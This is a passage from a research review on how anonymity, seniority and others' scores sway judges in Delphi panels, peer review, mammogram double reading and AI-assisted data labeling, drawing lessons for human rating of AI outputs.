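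The social identity account predicts that anonymity increases conformity only when people think of themselves as a group. Strangers who fill in a Delphi questionnaire may hardly do so, but raters who trained together, share a title such as "super rater" and compare their scores with another team's probably do. Postmes and colleagues accept that people comply more with a powerful outside group when it can identify them. Hiding raters' identities only from their peers therefore leaves pressure from supervisors in place, and could also make the team's habits more influential.

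### Reasons, facts and bare statistics

Panellists tend to move toward the median whether or not it is right, so researchers have looked for better feedback. Dalkey asked panellists whose answers lay outside the middle half to explain them, and shared the explanations with the whole panel. This did not make the groups more accurate. He also wondered whether the median was too obvious a target, and suggested telling panellists only where their own answer ranked in the group.

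Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tried this and found it no better than reporting the median and quartiles. But when they added a relevant fact to those statistics, accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount. A plausible reading is that new information helped the students more than additional opinions did.

Later results on reasons are more favourable, though they do not all agree. Gürçay and colleagues summarise three of these results. Best (1974) found that a panel given both statistics and reasons was more accurate than one given only statistics. Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) found that either kind of feedback was better than none. But Lorenz and colleagues (2011) showed people each other's estimates over five rounds and reported that they were no more accurate than people who worked alone.

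In an experiment by Gürçay and colleagues, students answered 16 questions privately, discussed each one for 90 seconds in an online chat of eight to ten people, and then answered privately again. Individual estimates became significantly more accurate on 12 of the questions. Students who answered twice without a discussion did not improve significantly on any.

The students committed to an estimate before they talked and did not have to agree afterwards, which may explain why this result seems to contradict RAND's results on discussion. The result is weaker evidence for the value of exchanging reasons, because the chat page also displayed everyone's first estimates and confidence ratings, and no group saw those numbers without the chat. The scores also measured individual accuracy, which improves whenever wild guesses move towards a reasonable middle. When the students' pay depended on the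 group's accuracy, their answers drew closer together on 88% of the questions and became more accurate on 75%.

Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, use social psychology to make the case for sharing reasons. They argue that pressure towards consensus survives in Delphi and lowers accuracy when a minority is right. Panellists may also treat another person's confidence as a sign of status, even when it is a poor guide to expertise. A written argument gives them something else to judge. But Bolger and Wright also cite research in which people gave too much weight to their own opinions and too little to advice, so a panel whose members never change their minds is not ideal either. They want the people furthest from the truth to change their minds most.

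Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, tested the effect of group size in a forecasting task. Group size affected how likely people were to change their forecasts, but not how much the changes improved them.

Reading other people's reasons also takes time. Belton, Wright and colleagues, in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, investigate how large a panel can be before its members become overloaded or lose interest. It is hard to tell from experiments on working panels which feedback is best, because there is often no known answer to compare with the panel's. Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, compared two kinds of feedback in a real panel by measuring drop-out, changes of opinion, agreement and how useful the experts found the feedback. They described the results as "mixed messages".

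Another drawback of sharing reasons among raters is that they can reveal rank. If a comment begins "as a pharmacist", other raters learn its author's profession even with the name removed.

### What anonymity costs

An expert's judgment should sometimes count for more than other people's. Suppose a pharmacist and four other people independently judge which of two responses gives the correct dose. The pharmacist is right 90% of the time and each of the others 70%. A simple majority vote will be right 89% of the time, slightly less often than the pharmacist alone. A coordinator who knows which person is the pharmacist can follow that person's answer unless all four others disagree, and will be right 92% of the time.

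This works even if the other panellists don't know who the pharmacist is. The coordinator can weight the answers privately, preferably by past accuracy. Self-rated expertise is a poor substitute. In the RAND experiments, students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable were no more accurate than the whole group, though errors were smaller when a group's average self-rating was high.

Panellists often want to know something about each other so that they can put answers in context. Khodyakov (2023), in *Generating evidence using the Delphi method*, describes two compromises that RAND has developed. In the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, panellists usually meet between two rounds of ratings. This gives up anonymity, limits the panel to 18 people, and requires an experienced moderator to stop senior or vocal members from dominating. ExpertLens, an online system, typically shows whether a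 participant is, say, a clinician or a researcher, but not who they are. This keeps personal reputations out of the discussion, but the label is still a status cue, and a patient may well defer to anyone marked as a clinician. Journals face a similar choice when they decide what peer reviewers may know about each other.

Anonymity can also make people less accountable. Dalkey counted shared responsibility as an advantage because it freed panellists to say what they thought. But Bolger and colleagues cite research finding that when a group shares responsibility, some members put in less effort, especially if the group is large and scattered, as most Delphi panels are by design. The coordinator can still know who gave each answer, and can check it or ask for a reason. But panellists no longer have to defend careless answers in front of colleagues, and having to do so may have made them more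 careful.

### From estimates to preferences

In the 1960s, organisations were already using Delphi for questions without an answer key, such as how much weight to give each of their objectives. Dalkey proposed treating such judgments as estimates of a "correct" value if the answers clustered in a reasonable way and converged after feedback, and if similar groups independently reached similar judgments. He added that there is some evidence that answers converge very little when people report their personal feelings about something.

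Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, used Delphi to collect students' ratings of what matters in higher education and in the quality of life. The ratings mostly clustered around a single peak, different groups gave similar ratings, and feedback reduced the spread about as much as it does for factual questions. They concluded that Delphi suits value judgments too.

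The convergence is poor support for that conclusion, because Tolon's panellists also converged on figures that were false. The similarity between groups is better evidence of a shared view, though it may show only that students at one university think alike. Comparing the groups' private first answers would have revealed that similarity without any feedback.

Preference labeling can easily adopt Delphi's private first answer and its rule that nobody has to agree with the group. Whether a feedback round helps depends on the question. If one response contains a dead link or a wrong dose, raters who learn this before they choose again will probably choose better, as RAND's students did when given a relevant fact.

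When raters are asked which of two explanations they would rather receive, there is no correct answer for the group to approach. If raters on a Delphi panel joined the majority after seeing the split, this would look like progress towards consensus, but it would distort the finding about what raters prefer. Reducing the answers to a single group verdict would lose even more, because the verdict would be the majority's choice and the minority would disappear from the data.

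## Names, seniority and other people's scores in peer review

Peer reviewing is much like AI rating. Several people judge the same item, and at many computer science conferences they score it alone before professors and doctoral students discuss it together. Organisers can randomise what reviewers know about each other. Two such trials, and an experiment on medical faculty, help to separate the effects of who the other reviewers are, what scores they gave and who speaks first, which the Delphi experiments mixed together.

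### Hiding names at UAI 2022

At the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), three or four reviewers usually score each paper independently. They then read each other's reviews and discuss the paper on a typed online forum, where they may change their scores. A meta-reviewer, similar to an associate editor at a journal, decides whether to accept the paper.

For *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues randomly divided the papers and reviewers at the 2022 conference into two arms. Reviewers worked only on papers from their own arm, and only those in one arm could see the names of the others on the same paper. After withdrawals, 310 papers had discussions with names shown and 322 with names hidden, and each arm had 289 reviewers. Authors and reviewers stayed anonymous to each other throughout. The reviewers knew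 that the organisers were comparing forms of anonymity, but not the details.

The researchers wanted to know whether senior reviewers had more influence when their colleagues could see who they were. They counted professors and other professional researchers as senior, and graduate students and postdocs as junior. For each paper with at least one reviewer of each kind, they worked out whose score before the discussion was closest to the final decision, which meant the highest score if the conference accepted the paper and the lowest if it rejected it.

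Each paper counts as 1 if only senior reviewers gave the score closest to the final decision, −1 if only junior reviewers did, and 0 if the two groups tied. The average over all papers shows which group the decisions favoured. Suppose a professor gives a paper 7, a postdoc gives it 5 and a student gives it 4, with the postdoc and student counted as junior. The professor is closest if the paper is accepted, and the student is closest if it is rejected. The postdoc can't be closest in either case, even if the postdoc's arguments persuaded everybody. If the professor and the postdoc had both given a 7, an acceptance would count as 0.

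| Whose initial score was closest to the decision | Names hidden (242 papers) | Names shown (242 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewers only | 96 (40%) | 122 (50%) |
| A tie between senior and junior | 76 (31%) | 60 (25%) |
| Junior reviewers only | 70 (29%) | 60 (25%) |
| Average balance | 0.11 | 0.26 |

If names made no difference, about 4% of such trials would show a gap this large between the two balances (p = 0.04).

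A positive balance can arise without deference, because senior reviewers wrote about 60% of the reviews and would often be closest through numbers alone. If every reviewer on a paper were equally likely to be closest, the balance would be roughly 0.1 with names hidden and at most about 0.15 with names shown, since that arm had a slightly larger share of senior reviewers. Decisions therefore favoured senior reviewers about as often as their numbers would predict when names were hidden, and more often than that when names were shown.

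Senior reviewers may also judge papers better or argue more persuasively. But this should be equally true in both arms, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

The evidence is still fairly weak. The margin of error around the 0.15 difference runs from about zero to 0.3. Rastogi and colleagues also made several other comparisons in the same trial, which raises the chance that one would reach p = 0.04 by luck. If the effect is real, it is modest, with 26 more papers out of 242 (about one in nine) ending closest to a senior reviewer.

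### Who spoke, and how politely

Junior reviewers at UAI posted about as often with names shown (an average of 0.57 posts per paper) as with names hidden (0.58), so being able to see that a professor disagreed with them did not keep them quiet. Senior reviewers gained influence when their names were visible, even though they wrote fewer posts (0.40 compared with 0.49). Perhaps a named professor needs fewer posts to make a point, or perhaps juniors wrote more cautiously when names were shown, but post counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

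Reviewers wrote nothing in a paper's discussion about two-thirds of the time. Some of the influence may therefore have come from the initial reviews, which everybody could read and which showed reviewers' names in one arm of the experiment.

Some organisers worry that anonymous reviewers will be rude. Rastogi and colleagues had a language model rate the politeness of each post from 1 (highly impolite) to 5 (highly polite). The posts averaged 3.73 with names hidden and 3.71 with names shown. Individual ratings were noisy, with a correlation of only 0.42 between two runs on the same text, but the researchers averaged 60 runs for each post. Meta-reviewers could see who had written each post in both conditions, so the study did not test complete anonymity.

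Reviewers did not report feeling pressure from visible names. About 23% of those invited answered an anonymous survey. Reviewers in the arm with visible names said they felt slightly more comfortable disagreeing with others than those in the other arm (4.10 versus 3.85 on a five-point scale), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The survey respondents ranked feeling safe to express an opinion as the most important factor in choosing a policy, followed by protection from identity-related bias. Two of them described renowned researchers who had used their standing to give their reviews more weight. According to another comment, some well-known researchers reveal who they are even when the discussion is supposed to be anonymous.

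### What the UAI trial leaves open

The meta-reviewers, who made the decisions, knew the reviewers' names in both arms. If a meta-reviewer trusted a famous reviewer more, this would have affected both arms equally and would not show up in the comparison. The trial therefore measured only the influence that depended on reviewers knowing who the other reviewers were. In an AI rating programme where a team lead settles disagreements and knows everyone's rank, hiding names from the other raters would not change the lead's own deference to senior raters.

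The trial also can't show which decisions were better. Rastogi and colleagues describe the extra influence of senior reviewers as undue, but a professor who has worked on a method for 20 years may deserve extra weight when judging a paper about it. To find out, researchers would need to give both arms papers with known flaws and compare how many each arm caught. Rastogi and colleagues suggest such a test, but point out that it would require writing complete papers and would take up many reviewers' time.

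Some survey respondents gave reasons to show names: reviewers may take more care if colleagues can appreciate their work, a person's background helps others interpret their comments, and juniors can learn from senior colleagues. Others proposed revealing names after the discussion closes, which would keep some of these benefits. In a later summary, *Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other in Peer Review Discussions*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues report that other computer science conferences have drawn on the trial and become more inclined to hide names.

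### Invented scores from anonymous colleagues

The UAI reviewers could read each other's scores in both arms. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues measured the effect of seeing other reviewers' scores in *Social Influence among Experts*, using a Harvard Medical School competition for short proposals about computational approaches to health problems. In the competition, 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools reviewed 47 proposals. Most faculty members reviewed only one.

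Each reviewer privately gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8. The next screen showed this score beside a range, such as 2–5, which the researchers had made up but presented as other reviewers' scores. The range was always entirely above or below the reviewer's own score, so the other reviewers all seemed to disagree. The reviewer could then change their score. A control group saw only their own scores again and could also change them.

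Reviewers who saw invented scores changed their own in 47% of reviews, while the control group changed none of its 30 scores. Nearly nine in ten changes were by a single point, and all but one moved towards the invented scores. AI rating programmes could similarly show raters false labels to test how readily they defer.

The reviewers had little to fear from disagreeing, because they didn't know who the others were and only the competition's staff could see their decisions. Most of those who changed their scores presumably took the other scores as evidence. The researchers also varied whether they described the other reviewers as scientists in a similar field or as data science researchers. This made little difference, as reviewers changed their scores 48% of the time when the description matched their own discipline and 46% when it didn't. They may have overlooked the description or thought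 both kinds of expertise were relevant.

Moving towards other people's scores is often sensible. Suppose that two reviewers' scores, x and y, each equal a proposal's true quality plus a random error. The first reviewer wants the weighted average of the two scores that is likely to be most accurate. Teplitskiy and colleagues derive the weight that this reviewer should give to the colleague's score:

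b = (Vx − C) / (Vx + Vy − 2C)

Here Vx and Vy are the variances of the two reviewers' errors, which measure how large the errors tend to be, and C is their covariance, which measures how far the reviewers make the same mistakes. If the reviewers are equally reliable, b is one half, and the first should move halfway to the second's score. For example, a reviewer who gave a proposal 6 and learned that an equally reliable colleague gave it 3 should change the score to 4.5. By this standard, the medical faculty gave other people's scores too little weight, since they left their own scores unchanged more than half the time.

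The formula is meant to make one reviewer's score more accurate, but an organiser who averages the scores has a different interest. If both reviewers move halfway towards each other, the average stays the same, as on a Delphi panel, but the organiser can no longer see that they disagreed. If only one moves, the average shifts towards the other's score, so it matters whether some people yield more than others.

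### Who yielded more

After adjusting for seniority, confidence and other differences, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that women changed their scores 12.5 percentage points more often than men. The researchers measured citation records by h-index, the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Reviewers in the top tenth, with an h-index of about 68 or more, changed their scores about 26 percentage points less often than those in the bottom half.

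These differences do not seem to reflect the quality of the reviews. Women's initial scores differed from the mean of the other reviewers' scores by 1.22 points on average, and men's by 1.33. Women and men were also about equally confident. In an earlier draft, *Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues report that women and men spent almost the same time on each review. Reviewers with a higher h-index were no closer to the others' scores and tended to spend slightly less time. Distance from the mean is only a rough guide to quality, since the mean may be wrong, but nothing in these figures suggests that the reviewers who held firm had better reason to do so.

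The difference between women and men was largest when most of a proposal's reviewers were men, and it disappeared when women made up somewhere between half and 60% of them. The reviewers couldn't see this proportion, but the researchers used it as a stand-in for the gender balance of the reviewers' fields. They suggest that people who don't know whom they are being compared with rely on stereotypes about who is competent. If this is right, hiding names won't remove the difference, because reviewers still know their own gender and reputation.

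In this experiment, unequal yielding would shift a panel's average only slightly. Suppose one reviewer gives a proposal 7 and another gives it 3, each sees the other's score, and anyone who yields moves one point toward the other. If the first reviewer yields a quarter of the time and the second yields half of the time, the expected average is 5.125 instead of 5. This would affect only proposals close to the funding cut-off. However, human raters who must choose between two AI responses can yield only by reversing their whole label.

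### How the findings changed between versions

The 47% figure is well supported, but the findings on gender and citations are less secure because they come from two drafts. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues later published the experiment in a journal article, *Conservatism Gets Funded* (2021), which combined it with a second experiment and focused on a different question.

The sample is essentially the same in all three versions, each of which gives a total of 277 reviewers for this experiment. The abstract of the later draft gives 247, which leaves out the 30 people in the control group. Lane and colleagues count 244 reviewers who saw invented scores and 34 who didn't. Under either count, nobody in the control group changed a score.

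The estimated difference between women and men was also stable, at 12 to 14 percentage points across the two drafts. The citation result was less stable. In the earlier draft, the link between h-index and changing a score was no longer significant at the 5% level once Teplitskiy and colleagues adjusted for other differences. In the later draft, the link came mainly from the top tenth of reviewers, only about 29 people.

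The journal article neither confirms nor contradicts these results. It includes gender and academic rank only as background variables, and it measures whether scores went up or down on average. If women raised some scores and lowered others more often than men did, the increases and decreases would largely cancel out.

Whether the invented scores were higher or lower than the reviewer's own also mattered more in some analyses than in others. In the later draft, reviewers who had given very high scores lowered them 64% of the time, but those who had given very low scores raised them only 24% of the time. At the ends of the scale, though, the invented scores could only be closer to the middle, so these percentages mix the effect of direction with whatever distinguishes generous reviewers from harsh ones. For scores of 3 to 6, where the researchers chose the direction at random, reviewers changed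 about half of their scores whether the invented scores were higher or lower.

Lane and colleagues measured how far the scores moved and reached a different conclusion. Their second experiment had 92 reviewers and 50 proposals competing for $250,000. Across both experiments, reviewers lowered their scores by 0.76 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.45 points after seeing higher ones, compared with reviewers who saw scores like their own. When they looked only at the middle of the scale, the two figures were 0.63 and 0.56, and after adjusting for the original score and other differences they were 0.66 and 0.50. Low scores probably do influence reviewers more than high ones, but the size of the difference depends on the analysis.

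### Reasons that come after the score

The invented scores might have been unrealistic enough to exaggerate how much reviewers yield, so Lane and colleagues looked at 160 reviews in which the invented range happened to contain the real average of the other reviewers' scores. Reviewers changed about a third of these, lowering 40 and raising 14. The scores also became less spread out, even though nobody had seen an argument or a new fact. If the organisers had funded proposals using the changed scores, four of the top ten in the first experiment and two of the top five in the second would have lost their places.

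In the second experiment, reviewers also explained their decisions. One had given a proposal 5, saw scores of 1–3, and lowered the score to 3, saying that the applicants had not explained how they would control for something that might distort their results. The objection may be valid, but the reviewer apparently acted on it only after seeing scores that the researchers had made up. Among reviewers who saw lower scores, 85% of the comments were about the merits of the proposal, compared with 74% among those who saw higher scores and 62% among those who saw similar ones.

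When an AI rating programme asks raters to justify changing a label, they may likewise give sensible reasons for changes that were prompted by seeing someone else's label. Those reasons can still be useful because others can check them, but they don't show that the rater would have reached the same view alone.

### Who speaks first at ICML 2020

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid reviewers' names from each other in 2020. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) used that conference to test one kind of herding, in which people move toward the opinion of whoever speaks first. The researchers had reason to expect this effect because, in an earlier study of group decisions, the first solution proposed predicted the outcome better than the opinions members had given privately beforehand.

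The researchers chose 1,544 borderline papers on which the reviewers disagreed. For 755 of them, the most favourable reviewer received an email asking them to open the discussion, and the least favourable reviewer was later asked to contribute. The researchers reversed the order for the other 789. Many reviewers skip the discussion, so without the second request the two groups of papers might have differed in who took part as well as in who went first. The reviewers didn't know about the experiment.

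Many of them did as the email asked. The most favourable reviewer opened the discussion for 53% of papers in the first group and 9% in the second, while the least favourable opened it for 15% and 59%, respectively. The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.104). If reviewers followed whoever spoke first, the first group should have had the higher acceptance rate.

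The trial was large enough to rule out a strong effect in the expected direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances in the first group to 1 point more. The emails changed who opened the discussion for only about 44% of papers, so these figures may somewhat understate the opener's effect. Even after correcting for this, a favourable opener would raise the chance of acceptance by little more than 2 percentage points.

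The reviewers did influence each other. Those who opened discussions lowered their scores by 0.10 points on average in the first group and raised them by 0.20 in the second. The average score of all reviewers barely changed, but the scores on each paper became less spread out, by about the same amount in both groups. Reviewers moved towards the middle of their initial opinions, whoever spoke first.

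In a short summary, *Effect of Positive vs Negative Reviewer-Led Discussion on Herding and Acceptance Rates*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues conclude that peer review needs no specific measures against herding. That conclusion is broader than the trial supports. All the reviewers had committed to a score before the discussion and could read everyone else's reviews, so they seldom learned anything new about a colleague's position from the opening message. People who hear a colleague's opinion before forming their own might behave differently.

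### Why the three results are compatible

| | UAI 2022 | Medical faculty | ICML 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did reviewers score alone first? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could they see other scores? | Yes, in both arms | Only outside the control group, and the scores were invented | Yes, in both groups |
| Could they see names? | In one arm | No | No |
| What did the researchers vary? | Whether names were visible | Whether other scores appeared, and which | Who opened the discussion |
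| Main result | Decisions favoured senior reviewers more when names were visible | Reviewers changed 47% of scores | No sign that the opener swayed the decision |

The ICML result is compatible with the experiment on medical faculty, where reviewers often gave way. Every ICML reviewer could see the other scores, so the trial could not measure how much those scores mattered, only whether the opener had extra influence. The medical reviewers also faced colleagues who seemed united against them, while the ICML papers had real reviewers on both sides, whose changes of mind could cancel out.

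The ICML trial doesn't cast doubt on the UAI result. The ICML reviewers didn't know each other's names, so the rank of whoever opened a discussion could hardly affect them. A well-known professor who opened a discussion under their own name might have had more influence, but neither trial tested that.

Visible rank might also help explain why separate grant panels disagree about the same proposals. In several studies, discussion brought the members of each panel closer together, but the panels then agreed with each other less than individual reviewers had before discussion. Stelmakh and colleagues looked at whether the order of speaking was responsible and found no sign that it was. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that biases within each panel may be the cause. For example, if each panel moves towards the view of its most senior member, different panels will reach different judgements. Nobody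 appears to have tested this directly.

The UAI trial gives AI rating programmes some reason to hide raters' names from each other, since doing so reduced the influence of rank. The experiment on medical faculty suggests that raters would still respond to a message such as "two of three raters chose B", though perhaps not equally. If senior raters are less willing to change their labels, as the most highly cited scientists were, their labels will tend to prevail even when nobody knows whose they are.

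AI raters may yield more or less often than these reviewers did. The medical faculty were experienced specialists, and the competition's organisers did not penalise them for disagreeing, whereas some rating programmes do penalise raters for it. But a rater asked which answer they would rather receive may see less reason to yield than a scientist asked whether a proposal is sound.

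## Seeing an earlier label: mammogram readers and raters shown a model's answer

The peer reviewers in all three experiments gave a score before they saw anyone else's. At many breast screening centres, however, the second person to read a mammogram can see the first reader's decision from the start. Raters who check labels proposed by an AI model are in a similar position. In screening, later tests show which women had cancer, so researchers can check whether the second reader's deference did any harm.

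### Two readers, one of them informed

In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group decides, which is called arbitration. For blinded reading, the screening software can hide the first reader's decision by showing the second reader only the word "Entered".

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared blinded and unblinded reading for 1,119,191 women screened at 43 centres.

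| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 382,490 | 736,701 |
| Recalled by the first reader | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| First reader's recalls that the second reader disagreed with | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers found, as a share of all women | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |

When the first reader recalled a woman, the second reader disagreed less often if they could see that decision. A statistical model that adjusted for age, screening history, reader and centre gave a similar result. If the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the chance that the second would recall her too was 69.8% with blinding and 74.7% without.

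When the first reader did not recall the woman, blinding the second reader to that decision made almost no difference. The modelled chance that the second reader would recall her was 2.33% with blinding and 2.32% without. Second readers seem to have followed some of the first readers' decisions to recall a woman, but not their decisions against recall.

Cooper and colleagues did not measure how readers used the earlier decision, so the reason for this one-sided effect is unclear. Readers clear about 19 women in 20, so learning that a colleague cleared a woman tells them little. A recall is unusual and suggests that the colleague saw something suspicious. A second reader who dismisses it also risks being the one who missed a cancer a colleague had spotted.

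### How agreement bypasses arbitration

If the two readers disagree about a woman, arbitrators look at her images again. If both decide to recall her, most centres do so without arbitration, although some have also sent agreed recalls to arbitration to limit the number of women recalled. A second reader who goes along with a doubtful recall therefore removes the check that might have corrected it.

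First readers recalled 39,407 women in the unblinded group. If blinding had raised the rate of disagreement from 33.0% to 38.6%, about 2,200 more of these women would have gone to arbitration. Assuming that every agreed recall stood, arbitrators recalled only about one in five of the women they considered. By this rough estimate from the published totals, blinding would have spared about 1,800 women a recall, or 0.24% of the group.

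The observed recall rates after arbitration differed by 0.20 percentage points. The difference in cancers found was small enough to be chance, so blinded reading produced fewer false alarms for each cancer. The positive predictive value, which is the share of recalled women who had cancer, was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without. Centres therefore recalled about 4.5 women for every cancer found with blinding and 4.9 without.

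Cooper and colleagues also counted cancers that appeared within three years of a clear screening result. Screening caught 82.4% of all cancers with blinding and 82.6% without, so there is no sign that unblinded reading missed more.

### What else could explain the English figures

Second readers were usually blinded at 14 centres and usually not at 23, and practice was mixed at the other six. Blinding was not randomly assigned, so the centres that chose it may have had more experienced readers or served a different population.

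The first readers' decisions suggest that the centres differed. First readers recalled 0.26 percentage points fewer women where the second reader was blinded, although they decided first and so had no earlier decision to copy. This gap is larger than the 0.20-point gap in final recalls, so it could explain the lower final recall rate without any effect from arbitration. First readers may also behave differently when they know that a colleague will see their decision.

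The six mixed centres offer a fairer comparison because each used both blinded and unblinded reading. Among the 179,573 women screened there, the odds of recall were about 12% lower with blinding. But readers at these centres could choose whether to hide the first decision, and their choice may have varied between sessions. The comparison of positive predictive values was not adjusted for centre.

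The evidence that second readers followed the first reader's recalls is stronger than the evidence that blinding improved screening. If second readers at unblinded centres were just more cautious, they should also have recalled more of the women the first reader had cleared, but they did not. First readers at these centres recalled slightly more women, so their recalls were presumably less clear-cut. Second readers should therefore have disagreed with those recalls more often, but they disagreed less.

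### Why blinding had a different effect in the Netherlands

Researchers compared blinded and unblinded reading in the Dutch screening programme by alternating the two methods month by month over 87,487 screens. Alternating made differences between centres a less likely explanation for any difference between the methods, although it was not randomisation. The programme had no arbitration at the time, so if either reader recalled a woman, she went to hospital for tests.

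Programme sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches, counting those that appear before the next screen as missed. Cooper and colleagues cite Dutch figures of 83% with blinding and 76% without. Blinding also led to more false alarms. For every 1,000 women, it would find 0.9 more cancers at screening and recall 4.4 more women.

Blinding was associated with more recalls in the Netherlands and fewer in England. Arbitration explains much of this difference. When readers disagreed, a Dutch woman was referred to hospital, while an English woman's images went to arbitrators, who usually cleared her.

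However, the studies seem to have found deference in opposite directions. When a Dutch second reader went along with a first reader's recall, the outcome did not change, since the woman would go to hospital anyway. Unless first readers changed their behaviour, unblinded reading could lower sensitivity only if second readers became less willing to recall women whom the first reader had not recalled. English second readers showed no such reluctance. Perhaps readers find it harder to contradict a colleague when doing so sends a woman straight to hospital than when it only prompts another look. Cooper and colleagues say their results align with the Dutch ones but do not discuss this difference.

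The Dutch team later asked a third reader to settle the disputed cases retrospectively. With this simulated arbitration, the positive predictive value was 31.2% for blinded reading and 27.5% for unblinded reading, and blinding slightly reduced recalls. This matches the English pattern, though the third reader knew the decision would not affect any patient's care.

An independent second reader finds cancers that the first reader misses. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 Dutch screens in which the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. The first readers' recalls led to 616 cancers. Second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. A second reader who always copied the first would have missed those 82, or about 12% of the cancers found by the two readers, but would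 also have avoided 530 false alarms. The extra cancers were more often low-grade, and some might never have harmed the woman.

Even this blinding was incomplete, because the radiologists could see whether the mammographer who took the images would have recalled the woman. According to *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, hiding the first reader's report had been too complicated when mammograms were on film, so second readers just tried not to look at it before deciding.

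### Five raters, one set of suggestions

An AI model can propose labels for thousands of texts for people to check. Raters can disagree with the model without worrying about causing offence, as they might with a senior colleague. But every rater may see the same suggestion, so one mistake by the model can affect all of their labels for that text.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this with 410 crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). In the main experiment, workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, with five workers per excerpt. They chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", and could apply several to the same excerpt.

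One group worked without help. The others saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4, shown as a list of "suggested tags", as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as options already highlighted on the screen.

| GPT-4's labels that raters also chose | No suggestions | Suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five raters | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
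| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. All three had a large effect, even the plain list that did not mention AI, so raters did not need to know whose opinion they were following. Highlighting the labels in advance produced the most unanimous choices. Schroeder and colleagues got similar results with suggestions from another model, Llama, though the overlap was smaller.

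These raters were no longer giving independent judgments, so their higher agreement did not show that they had become more reliable. Their labels had also changed. The majority applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with the plain list. A health department that counted the labels would get a very different idea of why people chose to be vaccinated.

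The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels against the raters' majority choices using F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when the model adds labels the raters rejected or leaves out labels they chose. GPT-4's average score was 0.47 against the unaided raters and 0.79 against raters who had seen its suggestions. Its labels were the same both times, so the score rose because the raters who saw the suggestions chose labels closer to them. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

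Some of this shift may have been an improvement, since raters who choose from 20 labels can overlook one that fits, and a suggestion may remind them of it. Raters who saw suggestions felt they understood the task better and did no worse on questions that checked their understanding. But the excerpts have no agreed correct labels, so the experiment can't separate useful reminders from deference.

Raters took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, partly because they also had to say how helpful the suggestions were.

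### When raters commit to an answer first

Schroeder and colleagues compared separate groups, so they could not tell whether any individual changed their mind. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, recorded each person's answer before and after they saw a suggestion. Each of 124 crowdworkers labelled three short news items as left, centre or right. After labelling an item, they saw an OpenAI model's label with a brief or detailed explanation, then labelled the item again.

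The raters changed 51 of 372 labels (14%) after seeing the model's answers. The share of their labels that matched the model's rose from 61% to 72%, and their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, rose from 0.18 to 0.28. But the share that matched the reference labels, which were based on each publisher's known leaning, stayed at 47%.

The average did not change because two opposite effects offset each other. The workers' accuracy rose from 68% to 76% when the model's label matched the reference and fell from 26% to 18% when it did not. Their confidence rose by about the same amount in both cases.

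Workers who had first disagreed with the model were more likely to adopt its label after a detailed explanation (42%) than after a brief one (15%). The model sometimes gave an item different labels with the two kinds of explanation, but the gap remained when Wang and colleagues excluded those items.

The reference labels are a convention rather than the truth, and two trained researchers matched them only 90% and 82% of the time. No group answered twice without seeing the model's label, so some of the 51 changes could have been second thoughts, although 42 of them were to the model's label.

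These workers followed suggestions less than Schroeder's did, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer, but the tasks and models differed too much to be sure. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels personal characteristics mentioned in text, shows suggestions only after people have made their own judgment, to reduce the risk of anchoring them on the model's answer. The model could still help at that stage, since it found some relevant examples that the original annotators had overlooked in a set of difficult items reviewed by an expert.

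### Hints, evidence and verdicts

A model can also offer hints without proposing the final label. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed annotators a model's separate judgments of a text and an image, and the annotators then decided whether the two were hateful in combination. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.59) and rose to 0.94 only after the researchers removed about a third of the items, mostly for lack of consensus.

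In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared different kinds of help for paid raters who were fact-checking sentences written by Gemini. They focused on 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. Raters who saw the AI fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did very well when it was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

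Raters who saw only search results and quotations did better than unaided raters when the fact-checker was right (79% compared with 71%) and no worse when it was wrong (64% compared with 62%). This resembles RAND's finding that a relevant fact helped Delphi panellists more than a summary of opinions. In a later round with more practised raters, however, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the verdict, reasoning and confidence together made raters less accurate overall.

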